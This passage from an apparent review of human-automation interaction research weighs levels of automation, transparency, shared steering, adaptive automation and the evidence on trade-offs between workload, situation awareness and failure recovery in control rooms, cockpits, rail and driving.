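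They also doubted that finer levels would help. They thought complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, because much of a complex system's behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can predict from the parts. They would rather build a prototype, test it with real operators and generalise from the results.

Their second complaint is that a designer who asks which level to choose will consider only changing the level. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that coordinates the rest. They also had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels.

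Airlines also had trouble with levels of automation. Abbott, McKenney and Railsback reported in 2013, for a working group on cockpit automation, that several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels as a strict hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately and in different combinations, which do not fit a single ranking. After some experience, the airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

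The other example comes from oil drilling. At a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, described two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anybody present found the concept useful, and nobody did. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

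Each example is weak evidence on its own. The airlines were writing rules for pilots who use existing equipment, not deciding what equipment to build. Their problem was also with a single scale for the whole aircraft, whereas the 2000 model rates each stage of each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence and replied that researchers who add a scale for every function will end up describing each system individually and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive. The drilling example is one question put to one room, but Chapman's technical section had discussed levels at five or six meetings, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the silence.

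The engineers may also have wanted design guidance, which Sheridan and Verplank did not intend their 1978 levels to provide, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. That defense applies to the original scale but not to the 2000 model, which came with a design procedure.

### Kaber's defence

Kaber agreed that experiments on levels of automation had produced conflicting results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep the models because they are handy and are the best thing human factors researchers have to offer designers, who should not have to give them up before a replacement exists. Kaber proposed describing in more detail what people do at each level.

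Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly is not very handy, especially in safety-critical work. They also argued that critics can reject a theory without supplying a replacement. After about 65 years of unreliable predictions, they thought the problem was more likely to be the concept itself than a lack of data.

Both sides have a point, because designers use levels for two purposes. Designers who use them to predict outcomes need evidence that the predictions are accurate, even if no alternative is available. They need much less evidence to use levels as a list of options, because the list only has to draw their attention to choices such as the one between approval and veto. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, took a more favourable view of the predictions, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could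 meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Sheridan was less hopeful about a predictive science of design. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, later proposed a compromise that assigned the rival methods to different phases of a project. Designers would use levels early on, to list feasible ways of dividing the work and predict their effects. During detailed design and testing, they would analyse how the person and the machine depend on each other, and chart which of them *can* do each job as well as which one normally does it. Once the system was in service, they would watch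 for shortcuts that operators invent and revise the displays to suit them. The plan is sensible, but it has five methods for the concept phase alone, and few project teams are likely to pay for all of them.

Researchers still use levels of automation. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) uses them to study new reactors, where economic pressure is pushing designers towards more automation.

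### Automation and control as separate dimensions

On the ten-point scale, the human loses control as the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this assumption and puts the amount of automation and the amount of human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. He recommends this combination for complex tasks in varied settings, but not for everything. An airbag has to inflate without waiting for human input, and a person learning the piano wants to do the playing.

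Shneiderman's example of a pump that gives pain medication to a hospital patient is a good test of the idea.

| Design | Automation | Patient's control | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip bag | Low | Low | Delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals |
| Sensor-driven pump | High | Low | Varies the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Trigger pump | Low | High | Delivers a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger |
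| Trigger pump that sets the dose | High | High | Waits for the patient to squeeze, then works out a suitable dose |

Both trigger pumps need protection against overdoses. On the simpler one, an interlock typically disables the trigger for six to ten minutes after each dose and limits the total dose over one to four hours. With an eight-minute lockout, a patient could get no more than eight doses in an hour, however often they squeezed.

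The last pump in the table is hard to place on the ten-point scale. It does nothing until the patient acts, which resembles level 5, but the patient never approves the size of the dose, which resembles level 7 or higher. It is also probably the best of the four. Sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels, and a patient in pain will struggle to calculate a safe dose. The design gets each piece of information from whichever party has it, so adding automation has not required taking away the patient's trigger. Shneiderman is right that more automation need not mean less human control, and the single scale is misleading on this point.

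But suppose the patient squeezes the trigger and the pump calculates that another dose would be dangerous. The patient either gets the dose or does not, so more authority for the pump over that decision means less for the patient. The design gives that authority to the pump. The device can be high on both dimensions because it combines several decisions, but the old trade-off remains in any decision on which the person and the machine might disagree. Somebody also has to choose the length of the lockout, weighing the overdoses that a longer one prevents against the additional time it leaves some patients in pain.

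The design also creates a new monitoring job, because Shneiderman would have staff in a hospital control centre watch over hundreds of these pumps and deal with failures. They would be watching a screen for rare events, which is the kind of work that makes people complacent. Shneiderman acknowledges that vigilance and lost skill remain difficult problems, and that researchers still need objective measures of control. Without such measures, a manufacturer could claim that almost any pump with a button gives the patient a high degree of control.

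### Displays that show what the automation is doing

When an automatic system works out of sight, the operator sees only the result. A valve that will not open may be broken, or an interlock may be holding it shut for a good reason. A display that shows when the interlock is active lets the operator tell the difference without investigating. Human factors researchers call this transparency.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the transparency principle in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. In the first two, the displays showed what interlocks, controllers, protection systems and small automatic programs were doing to individual plant components, and the crews benefited as expected. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures and had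 its own dedicated displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

This may be because an interlock's state is a single fact, while a program working through a procedure has a plan, which is harder to convey while the situation is changing. The displays may also have been less effective. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that transparency will help with automation that behaves like an agent. The conflict tool is closer to such an agent than to an interlock, so drawing its planned turns on the radar display may not save the ten seconds.

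Research on military software agents gives similar grounds for caution. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of the leading framework for making such agents transparent. Task performance improved as predicted in some tests but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. The experimenters also built quite different displays from the same framework, which makes the results hard to combine.

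In other branches of engineering, "transparent" has almost the opposite meaning and describes technology that works so smoothly that its users do not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues conclude from correspondence between developers and the regulator that Boeing deliberately designed the 737 MAX's MCAS software to be transparent in this sense. The manual did not describe MCAS, so pilots who needed to counter it had little chance of knowing what it was. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. Hiding automation does have an advantage, because every extra indication competes for the operator's attention. Skraaning and colleagues allow that automation might run invisibly to free up the operator if it is fail-safe, but MCAS, which depended on one sensor, was not fail-safe.

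### Control shared continuously

Under shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, whereas with ordinary automated steering they trade control and only one steers at a time. Usually, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel, which the driver can follow or resist without switching the system off. The driver can feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering, and is already holding the wheel if the automation fails.

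*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) sets out a debate that three Dutch researchers, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, had held in front of their students for ten years. Abbink argues for sharing control, de Winter argues for trading it, and Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions. Abbink's best evidence is a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off the road.

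De Winter replied that such a failure at such a moment is very rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed from the centre of the lane by an average of 7.4 centimetres with shared control and 8.7 without it. With shared control, they also drove faster, at about 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which offset some of the safety gain. Weakening the guidance at high speed can prevent this increase in speed. A driver who tries to change lanes while the automation is steering to stay in the lane will also feel the wheel push back, and drivers who dislike that may turn the system off.

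De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulated emergency in which a car had to steer around a pedestrian. The automation either avoided the collision or, when the experimenters made it fail, steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumed the automation would be right in 99 percent of emergencies and calculated the expected number of collisions.

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
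|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

The ten collisions are the 1 percent of cases in which the automation is wrong. Most of the others happen because shared control allows the driver to make mistakes too. De Winter calculated that the automation alone would still do better than shared control if it were right only 75 percent of the time.

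These results are compatible because the automation failed every time in the curve experiment, whereas de Winter assumed that it almost never fails in the emergency. Abbink also objected that emergency systems act only at the last moment, when a driver could hardly help, so they are weak evidence about who should steer for the rest of the journey. According to de Winter and colleagues, Petermeijer answered that trading control suits simple environments, where the car can warn the driver well before a takeover, and sharing control suits moderately complex ones, where it can't. Petermeijer expected traded control to suit more environments as automation improved, and driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. The choice between sharing and trading control therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how quickly the driver can recover, which an advocate of expected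 cost would also want to know.

### Changing the level during use

The adaptive automation in Inagaki's take-off model responds to the situation, but a system can also respond to the operator. It might take over some of the work when a controller's performance drops, when traffic increases, or when brain activity suggests overload, and give it back when things calm down. The aim is to help controllers when they need it and keep them in practice the rest of the time.

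*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment that separated the benefit of good timing from the benefit of help in general. Students tracked a target. One group got help whenever their brain activity indicated a rising workload, a second got the same help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random. The first group tracked the target better than either of the others and reported less workload.

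There is less evidence that adaptive automation helps people catch failures. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that tested this directly, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in 1996. In a flight simulation, participants without professional experience flew and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Some of them occasionally had to monitor the engines themselves. Afterward, they were about 66 percent better at noticing when the automation failed. But one of the groups took over monitoring on a fixed schedule, regardless of what they were doing or how well they were coping. The benefit may therefore come from occasional practice, which a supervisor could schedule without an adaptive system.

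Switching can also cause problems. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which changes in automation made performance worse under a heavy workload, apparently because they distracted people who were already busy. An operator who misses a change may also act as though the machine were still doing a job that is now the operator's. If the trigger is a measurement that hovers around its threshold, the system may switch back and forth repeatedly. A short delay before each change reduces this but also delays the help. Operators generally prefer to make the switch themselves, which avoids surprises but gives them one more thing to do when they are overloaded.

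The results are hard to apply to a control room. Most of the participants were students using simplified simulations. Some experimenters also compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so any improvement they found might have come from the automation itself rather than from its being adaptive.

### The price of a better design

Wickens and Sebok give four responses to automation that improves routine performance but makes recovery from failures worse. Designers can accept the problem where failures do little harm, as with a photocopier. They can automate less, for example by letting a machine diagnose faults while people decide what to do, if the smaller losses from failure justify the extra work. They can improve the displays so that operators understand what is happening without much effort. Or they can train operators on failures, preferably by letting them experience one in a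 simulator instead of only warning them about it.

Accepting the problem and automating less both mean choosing a degree of automation, and both require comparing costs. People who hold the fourth view prefer better displays and training, because these might improve recovery while keeping the routine benefits. An advocate of expected cost would reply that displays and training also have costs, which belong in the same calculation.

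The earlier example with two conflict tools can show how this works. The level 4 tool was cheaper on average when the loss $L$ from an unrecovered failure exceeded 10,000. Suppose a new display adds 0.1 an hour to the routine cost of the level 6 tool, for equipment, training and the attention it takes up, and raises recovery from 50 to 80 percent of failures. The expected costs are now

$$\text{level 4: } 1.0 + 0.00001\,L \qquad\qquad \text{level 6 with display: } 0.7 + 0.00002\,L$$

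and the break-even loss rises to 30,000. The display has made level 6 the better choice for a much wider range of losses, but above 30,000 level 4 is still cheaper. If the display turns out to be useless, as the displays for procedure automation may have been, recovery stays at 50 percent and the break-even loss falls to 7,500. The designer would have been better off without it.

Redesign could remove the trade-off between these two tools if it made recovery at level 6 as good as at level 4 while keeping the routine cost lower. Level 6 would then be the better choice however large the loss. This possibility is the best reason to try redesign before arguing about weights. But the methods tested so far tend to introduce new trade-offs. A driver who shares the steering must keep holding the wheel, so cannot read on the motorway. Controllers who spend a day practising failures in a simulator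 cannot handle traffic that day. An adaptive tool that hands work back often enough to preserve their skill provides less of the relief it was bought for.

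## Does lower workload cost situation awareness?

Handing work back to controllers to keep them alert makes sense only if they lose track of the traffic when a machine takes over the work. If they do, a designer has to decide how much awareness to give up for each second of relief. In the scoring example, the tool that relieved controllers most also left them slowest to recover, and half of the first set of weights went on those two criteria. A tool that lightened the work and left controllers just as aware of the traffic would remove one of the main reasons for the conflict between those criteria, and with it much of the weighting problem.

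Lower workload could either reduce situation awareness or improve it. A controller who works out each conflict by hand knows the traffic partly because of that work, so a controller whose tool does it may know the traffic less well. But an overloaded controller also loses track of aircraft. If a tool took over the typing and routine transfers, the controller would have more time to look at the radar, and awareness might improve.

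### The lumberjack effect

The main evidence for a trade-off between low workload and situation awareness is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They tested the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. On this account, more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

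The researchers found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. In each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0 and ranked the other designs above it by degree of automation. They then ranked the same designs on each outcome. Two designs got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they shared one. The agreement between two such rankings is a number called Kendall's tau:

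$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{P_a \times P_o}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of designs that rank in the same order on automation and on the outcome, and $D$ is the number that rank in opposite orders. $P_a$ is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and $P_o$ is the number that differ on the outcome. Tau runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and people perform significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. Tau is then $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 0.816$, regardless of how much better they perform.

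The researchers averaged tau across the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Published p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit for routine performance is well supported. The p value for awareness comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double it, to about 0.10. The p value for workload also appears to be an error. The published t value for those 12 experiments, −1.284, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the printed number. Workload fell with automation in six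 of the 12 experiments, showed no difference in four, and rose sharply in two.

These averages don't show whether workload and awareness fell together. Eight of the experiments measured both, and their separate correlations fall into several patterns.

| As automation increased | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Workload fell and awareness fell | 3 |
| Workload fell and awareness improved | 1 |
| Workload rose and awareness improved | 1 |
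| Workload did not change and awareness fell | 1 |
| Neither changed | 2 |

Three of the eight experiments show strongly that people lost situation awareness when their workload fell. But the eight together don't support the researchers' conclusion that workload and awareness trade off directly and that a division of work can serve only one of them, since in one experiment it served both.

How the researchers measured awareness is also a problem. Some experimenters had asked participants directly about the state of the system, but in other cases the researchers inferred poor awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine. A participant who makes that mistake may have lost awareness, or may have known the situation and trusted the machine anyway. And if mistakes during a failure count as poor awareness, a link between awareness and performance during failures is partly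 a result of how awareness was measured.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The most useful result for a designer came from six experiments in which the less automated design only analysed information and the more automated one selected actions. For the conflict tool, this is the difference between flagging a conflict and proposing a turn. In these six, the correlation between automation and performance when the automation failed was −0.90, against −0.34 overall, while the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68. The researchers, like the National Research Council panel before them, thought that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves. They advised leaving people some part in selecting and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

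This would help to explain the mixed results on workload and awareness. Operators might lose little awareness when automation relieves them of gathering and combining data, but a lot when it relieves them of deciding. If so, a designer could automate the early stages heavily without much worry, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended for air traffic control in 2000.

However, the evidence for the −0.90 figure is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.816 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both. Two experiments from one team can't establish a boundary that holds in cockpits and reactor control rooms, though the idea may well be right.

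### Why ranks cannot set weights

A designer could not turn the correlations in the meta-analysis into weights, even if every one were beyond dispute. For example, suppose three conflict tools leave the controller with 36, 24 and 16 seconds of work per minute, and controllers answer questions about the traffic in two imaginary experiments.

| | 36 seconds of work | 24 seconds | 16 seconds | Awareness lost per second of relief |
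|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, experiment A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 0.2 points |
| Correct answers, experiment B | 90% | 60% | 30% | 3 points |

If all the differences are significant, automation has a rank correlation of −1 with workload and −1 with awareness in both experiments. But for the same reduction in workload, awareness falls fifteen times as much in experiment B as in A. Most designers would accept the most automated tool based on A and refuse it based on B, but they can't tell from the rank correlations which situation they are in.

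Statistical significance makes this worse, because it depends on how many people took part. A large experiment can rank two designs differently when they are one percentage point apart, while a small one may leave designs tied that are 20 points apart. The values of −0.242 for workload and −0.294 for awareness therefore describe how consistently the experiments pointed in one direction. They don't show that people lose slightly more awareness than they gain in relief from workload.

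Ranks also don't show the shape of the relationship. Awareness might decline a little with every added degree of automation, or it might hold steady over a wide range and then drop. If it holds steady, a designer can automate up to the drop and reduce workload without reducing awareness. The researchers recognised that a flat stretch would allow a firm recommendation, but they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without a loss of awareness. They also cast doubt on earlier claims that a medium level is best. With ranked data from 18 experiments on different tasks, a flat stretch would have been very hard to find even if it existed.

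### Professionals in the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found that automation changed it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how much workload people felt, and it found no change either.

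A finding of no significant change is limited evidence, because experimenters can rarely recruit many professionals. But Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data from reactor simulators, and *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes several studies that they had reanalysed. In one, from 2009, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators had kept up. After process experts had examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

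In another study, at a French simulator in 2002, automating the operating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. This is a weak test because the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and could ignore the automated procedures.

The experiment that started the argument was stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in 2019 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using data from 2002. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator followed procedures on a computer to test the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three degrees of automation. Their awareness rose as the computer did more, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

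The rise in awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05), though a test for a steady trend across the four versions showed a large effect. Crews with less clicking to do may have had more time to watch the plant. If so, automation helped awareness here, but the lack of any measured change in workload makes this explanation harder to confirm. But the crews rated their cooperation with the automation worse as it did more, and they reported more difficulty keeping up with the procedures.

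### Was it a fair test?

Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis joined a reply in 2020, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that their own evidence lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they praised the attempt to supply such evidence. But they listed five reasons why the experiment could not support the conclusions that Jamieson and Skraaning drew from it.

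Their most serious objection is that the automation never failed in the experiment. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose a machine's help or get wrong advice from it. A crew with a more capable procedure system might be expected to handle a stuck valve at least as well as other crews, so it is not surprising that the experiment found no harm.

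This objection is convincing about failure performance, but it explains the awareness result less well, because awareness should decline while the automation is still working. Designers also need to know about both kinds of failure. On the 737 MAX, the MCAS software responded as designed to a false sensor reading, so a test that simulated only software faults would have missed the problem.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that the experiment had measured awareness. The questionnaire asked operators which readings were important in the situation they had faced. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what someone taking over needs to know. They also objected that the answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This objection is weaker, because the same crews used all four versions and their general knowledge would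 not have grown each time the computer did more. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire by saying that it had picked up differences between scenarios in other experiments at the same laboratory. The questionnaire may well measure something real, but probably not whether operators knew what the plant was doing at a given moment.

The reply's third point was about the crews' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had set them aside because the performance measures didn't show the effect. Wickens and colleagues objected that the ratings came closest to the question under study, and asked why anyone had collected them if they were of so little use to designers. People can feel out of touch and still perform well, so the ratings don't prove that awareness fell. But licensed operators know a good deal about what would happen if their shift got harder,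 and a short simulation may not be demanding enough to reveal a problem.

The sample was also small, with only eight crews. In the simplest comparison, where each crew works with two versions, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of half a standard deviation on failure performance only about one time in four. It would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were larger than one standard deviation. The null result therefore rules out a very large loss of performance, but not a smaller one.

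Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could check whether automation had helped in normal operation and hurt in failures, the trade-off that defines the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues also complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had been quicker to find flaws in studies that supported the effect than in studies that did not.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. Wickens and colleagues had concluded only that the matter was open, which is the safer position on this evidence. The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to assume that automation always reduces awareness among professionals, but its measure is doubtful and its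 p-value borderline, so it is weak evidence that awareness doesn't fall.

### Relief and recovery, in seconds

Later experimenters have reported how large their effects were. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Half used automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and they had to work out which pairs would conflict and move one aircraft in each. The other half used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. Both kinds of automation dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

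The students with the more automated tool took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation, though they eventually resolved about as many. Their workload was only about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, which was not significant (p = 0.08), so the loss of recovery speed is clearer than the reduction in workload. They also intervened unnecessarily less often than students with the simpler tool, who more often acted on aircraft that were not going to conflict.

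A designer can use a figure like the 12-second delay, unlike a rank correlation. But it comes from students with about an hour of training on the simulation, using tools that missed one conflict in five. A controller with ten years' experience might recover faster, or might be slower after months in which the tool missed nothing. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness either, so the delay could have come from poorer awareness, from higher trust in the tool, which they did find, or from less practice during the session.

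They also compared each student's performance at different moments. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average, on a scale from 1 to 10, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. The researchers' previous study found no effect of workload on recovery, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a design that takes over the decisions may slow recovery, even though operators using any one design recover better when they are less busy.

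A study of rail signallers gives similar figures for experts. Signallers set the routes that trains take through junctions and stations. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, on a simulator of their own area. Each signaller worked in three conditions, in varying order: by hand, with a system that repeats fixed routes, and with a system that sets routes from the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains. Halfway through each half-hour run, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

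| | By hand | Fixed routes | Timetable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Average workload | 5.02 | 3.82 | 2.74 |
| Score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Sitting back and watching, in seconds | 22 | 236 | 365 |

More automation meant less work both before and after the platform closed, and a better overall score for the run. But workload rose most steeply with the timetable system when the platform closed. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this was partly because signallers had been following the situation less closely and had to work to catch up mentally. They couldn't test this because there was no validated way to measure situation awareness in rail signalling. The time signallers spent sitting back fits the explanation, although posture is a very indirect sign of what a person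 knows.

These are measurements rather than ranks, so they show something about the shape of the relationship. The fixed-route system delivered about half of the more complex system's workload relief and more than two-thirds of its improvement in performance, and workload rose much less when things went wrong. The difference in performance between the two automated systems was not significant. A railway worried about recovery might reasonably choose the simpler system. However, only six people took part and the disruption lasted only 15 minutes. The simulator also gave one score for the whole run, so the study cannot separate normal performance from performance after the closure.

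### Drivers who look away

The largest body of recent evidence comes from driving, where the supposed trade-off between workload and situation awareness fails in an unexpected way. With partial automation, a car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises and stays ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, and about half of the studies took place on real roads.

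They found no difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. The estimate was 0.039 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.076 to 0.154), so any average difference is probably small. But when the automation was on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation (0.513, 95 percent confidence interval 0.294 to 0.733). This shift appeared in simulators and on real roads.

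Where drivers look doesn't fully show what they know. An experienced driver may learn enough from a quick glance, and some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which a driver supervising automation has reason to check. But the shift away from the road remained when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the panel, and a driver looking out of the side window will not see the car in front brake. If the drivers did lose awareness, they lost it without any fall in workload.

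One explanation is that when the car takes over some of the work, drivers get bored and find something else to do, so their total workload ends up where it started. Some results support this. In studies that gave drivers the same extra task in both modes, they reported workload 0.578 standard deviations higher when driving by hand. In studies without an extra task, the difference disappeared. Automation therefore seems to free some capacity, which an overall measure of workload can miss if drivers fill it themselves. But the evidence that they fill it is limited. The increase in side tasks, such as texting, was significant only in the simulator studies, and there were just three of those. On real roads the increase was small.

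Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results on workload and side tasks, but not in those on where drivers looked. The workload measures also gave conflicting results. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly higher workload with automation, while drivers' own ratings tended to suggest lower workload.

If doing less work itself made people less aware, the only remedy would be to give some of the work back. But if awareness falls because people turn their attention elsewhere, a designer might protect it without making the driver steer again. For example, a camera could track the driver's eyes and sound a warning when they stay off the road too long. The warning can keep the driver looking at the road, but can't make them think about what they see.

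### What awareness is worth

Even a proven loss of awareness would matter little in an expected-cost calculation unless it worsened performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Of the influences on awareness it examined, the type of task had the strongest association, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from students at a screen to crews in a control room.

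Other researchers have doubted the link. Bakdash and colleagues reported in 2020 and 2022 that measures of awareness do not correlate well with performance. De Winter and Eisma cited this work in 2024 to argue that human factors research relies on invalid concepts. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses de Winter and Eisma of citing evidence selectively and disputes the analysis by Bakdash and colleagues.

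The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. A correlation of 0.3, which researchers conventionally call moderate, leaves 91 percent of the variation in performance unexplained. A correlation that size makes awareness worth measuring, but a designer can't use it to predict accurately how much more slowly controllers will recover when their awareness drops by ten points. Part of the correlation may also reflect skill, since good controllers probably know more about the traffic and handle it better. If so, a tool that lowered awareness would do less damage than the correlation implies.

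### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measured all three of workload, awareness and recovery from a failure of the automation itself, in professionals, in a way that lets a gain in one be weighed against a loss in another. Most also changed two things at once. When a tool chooses resolutions, the controller has less to do and no longer makes the decisions, so either change could explain a drop in awareness.

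An experiment could separate them by comparing four versions of the conflict tool.

| | Much of the routine work remains | The tool takes over the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Controller chooses each resolution | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Tool chooses each resolution | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The routine work would be tasks such as entering data and transferring aircraft. The experimenters would adjust the amount until versions 2 and 3 kept controllers equally busy, measured both by seconds of work per minute and by the controllers' own ratings. If lower workload itself reduces awareness, controllers should know less about the traffic with version 2 than with version 1, even though they make every decision in both. If the harm comes from not deciding, awareness should be about the same with versions 1 and 2 and worse with version 3.

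To measure awareness, the experimenters would stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask controllers where particular aircraft were and which would conflict next. In a separate run, they would let the tool work perfectly for several hours, long enough for controllers to stop expecting a failure, and then have it miss a conflict. They would record how long each controller took to recover. Each controller could do this run only once, because people watch more closely after a first failure. In another run, the experimenters might feed the tool false radar data to cover failures that begin outside the automation.

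The main obstacle is the number of participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in recovery as large as the one Griffiths and colleagues found, experimenters would need about 75 controllers who choose the resolutions and 75 who don't. Finding out whether relief affects the two groups differently would take several times as many. Balfe and colleagues could recruit only six signallers because the signal box was short of staff. But the railway already used their simulator for refresher training and assessment, and pilots, controllers and reactor crews also return to simulators regularly. If several employers built the same test into that training, they could collect 150 first failures in a year or two without taking anyone off shift.

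The result that designers need from it is a ratio,

$$k = \frac{\text{awareness lost}}{\text{seconds of work removed}},$$

with a margin of error, worked out separately for controllers who choose and controllers who don't, along with the recovery time that goes with each level of awareness. If $k$ turned out to be close to zero with a narrow margin when controllers still choose the resolutions, designers could remove routine work without having to weigh it against awareness at all. If it were, say, half a point per second, a tool that removed 12 seconds of work a minute would cost six points of awareness, and the regulator and the airline would at least be arguing about the same six points.

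## Can failure rates and losses be estimated well enough to weigh?

Six points of lost awareness do no harm until the conflict tool fails, so the regulator and the airline also need to know how often it will fail and how much damage a failure will do. People who want to minimize expected harm need these figures most, because they calculate it by multiplying the failure rate, the chance that the controller doesn't recover, and the size of the loss. If any one of the three is ten times too low, the expected harm will be too.

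The other views need less precise figures, but they all need some. Someone who sets a limit only has to know whether a design meets it, though that is very hard to check for catastrophic aircraft failures, where the limit is one per billion flight hours. Someone who scores each criterion separately can vary an uncertain failure rate and see whether the preferred design changes. A designer who would rather redesign the work still has to decide whether a new display is worth its cost, and de Winter had to assume a success rate for the automation to argue against shared steering in emergencies.

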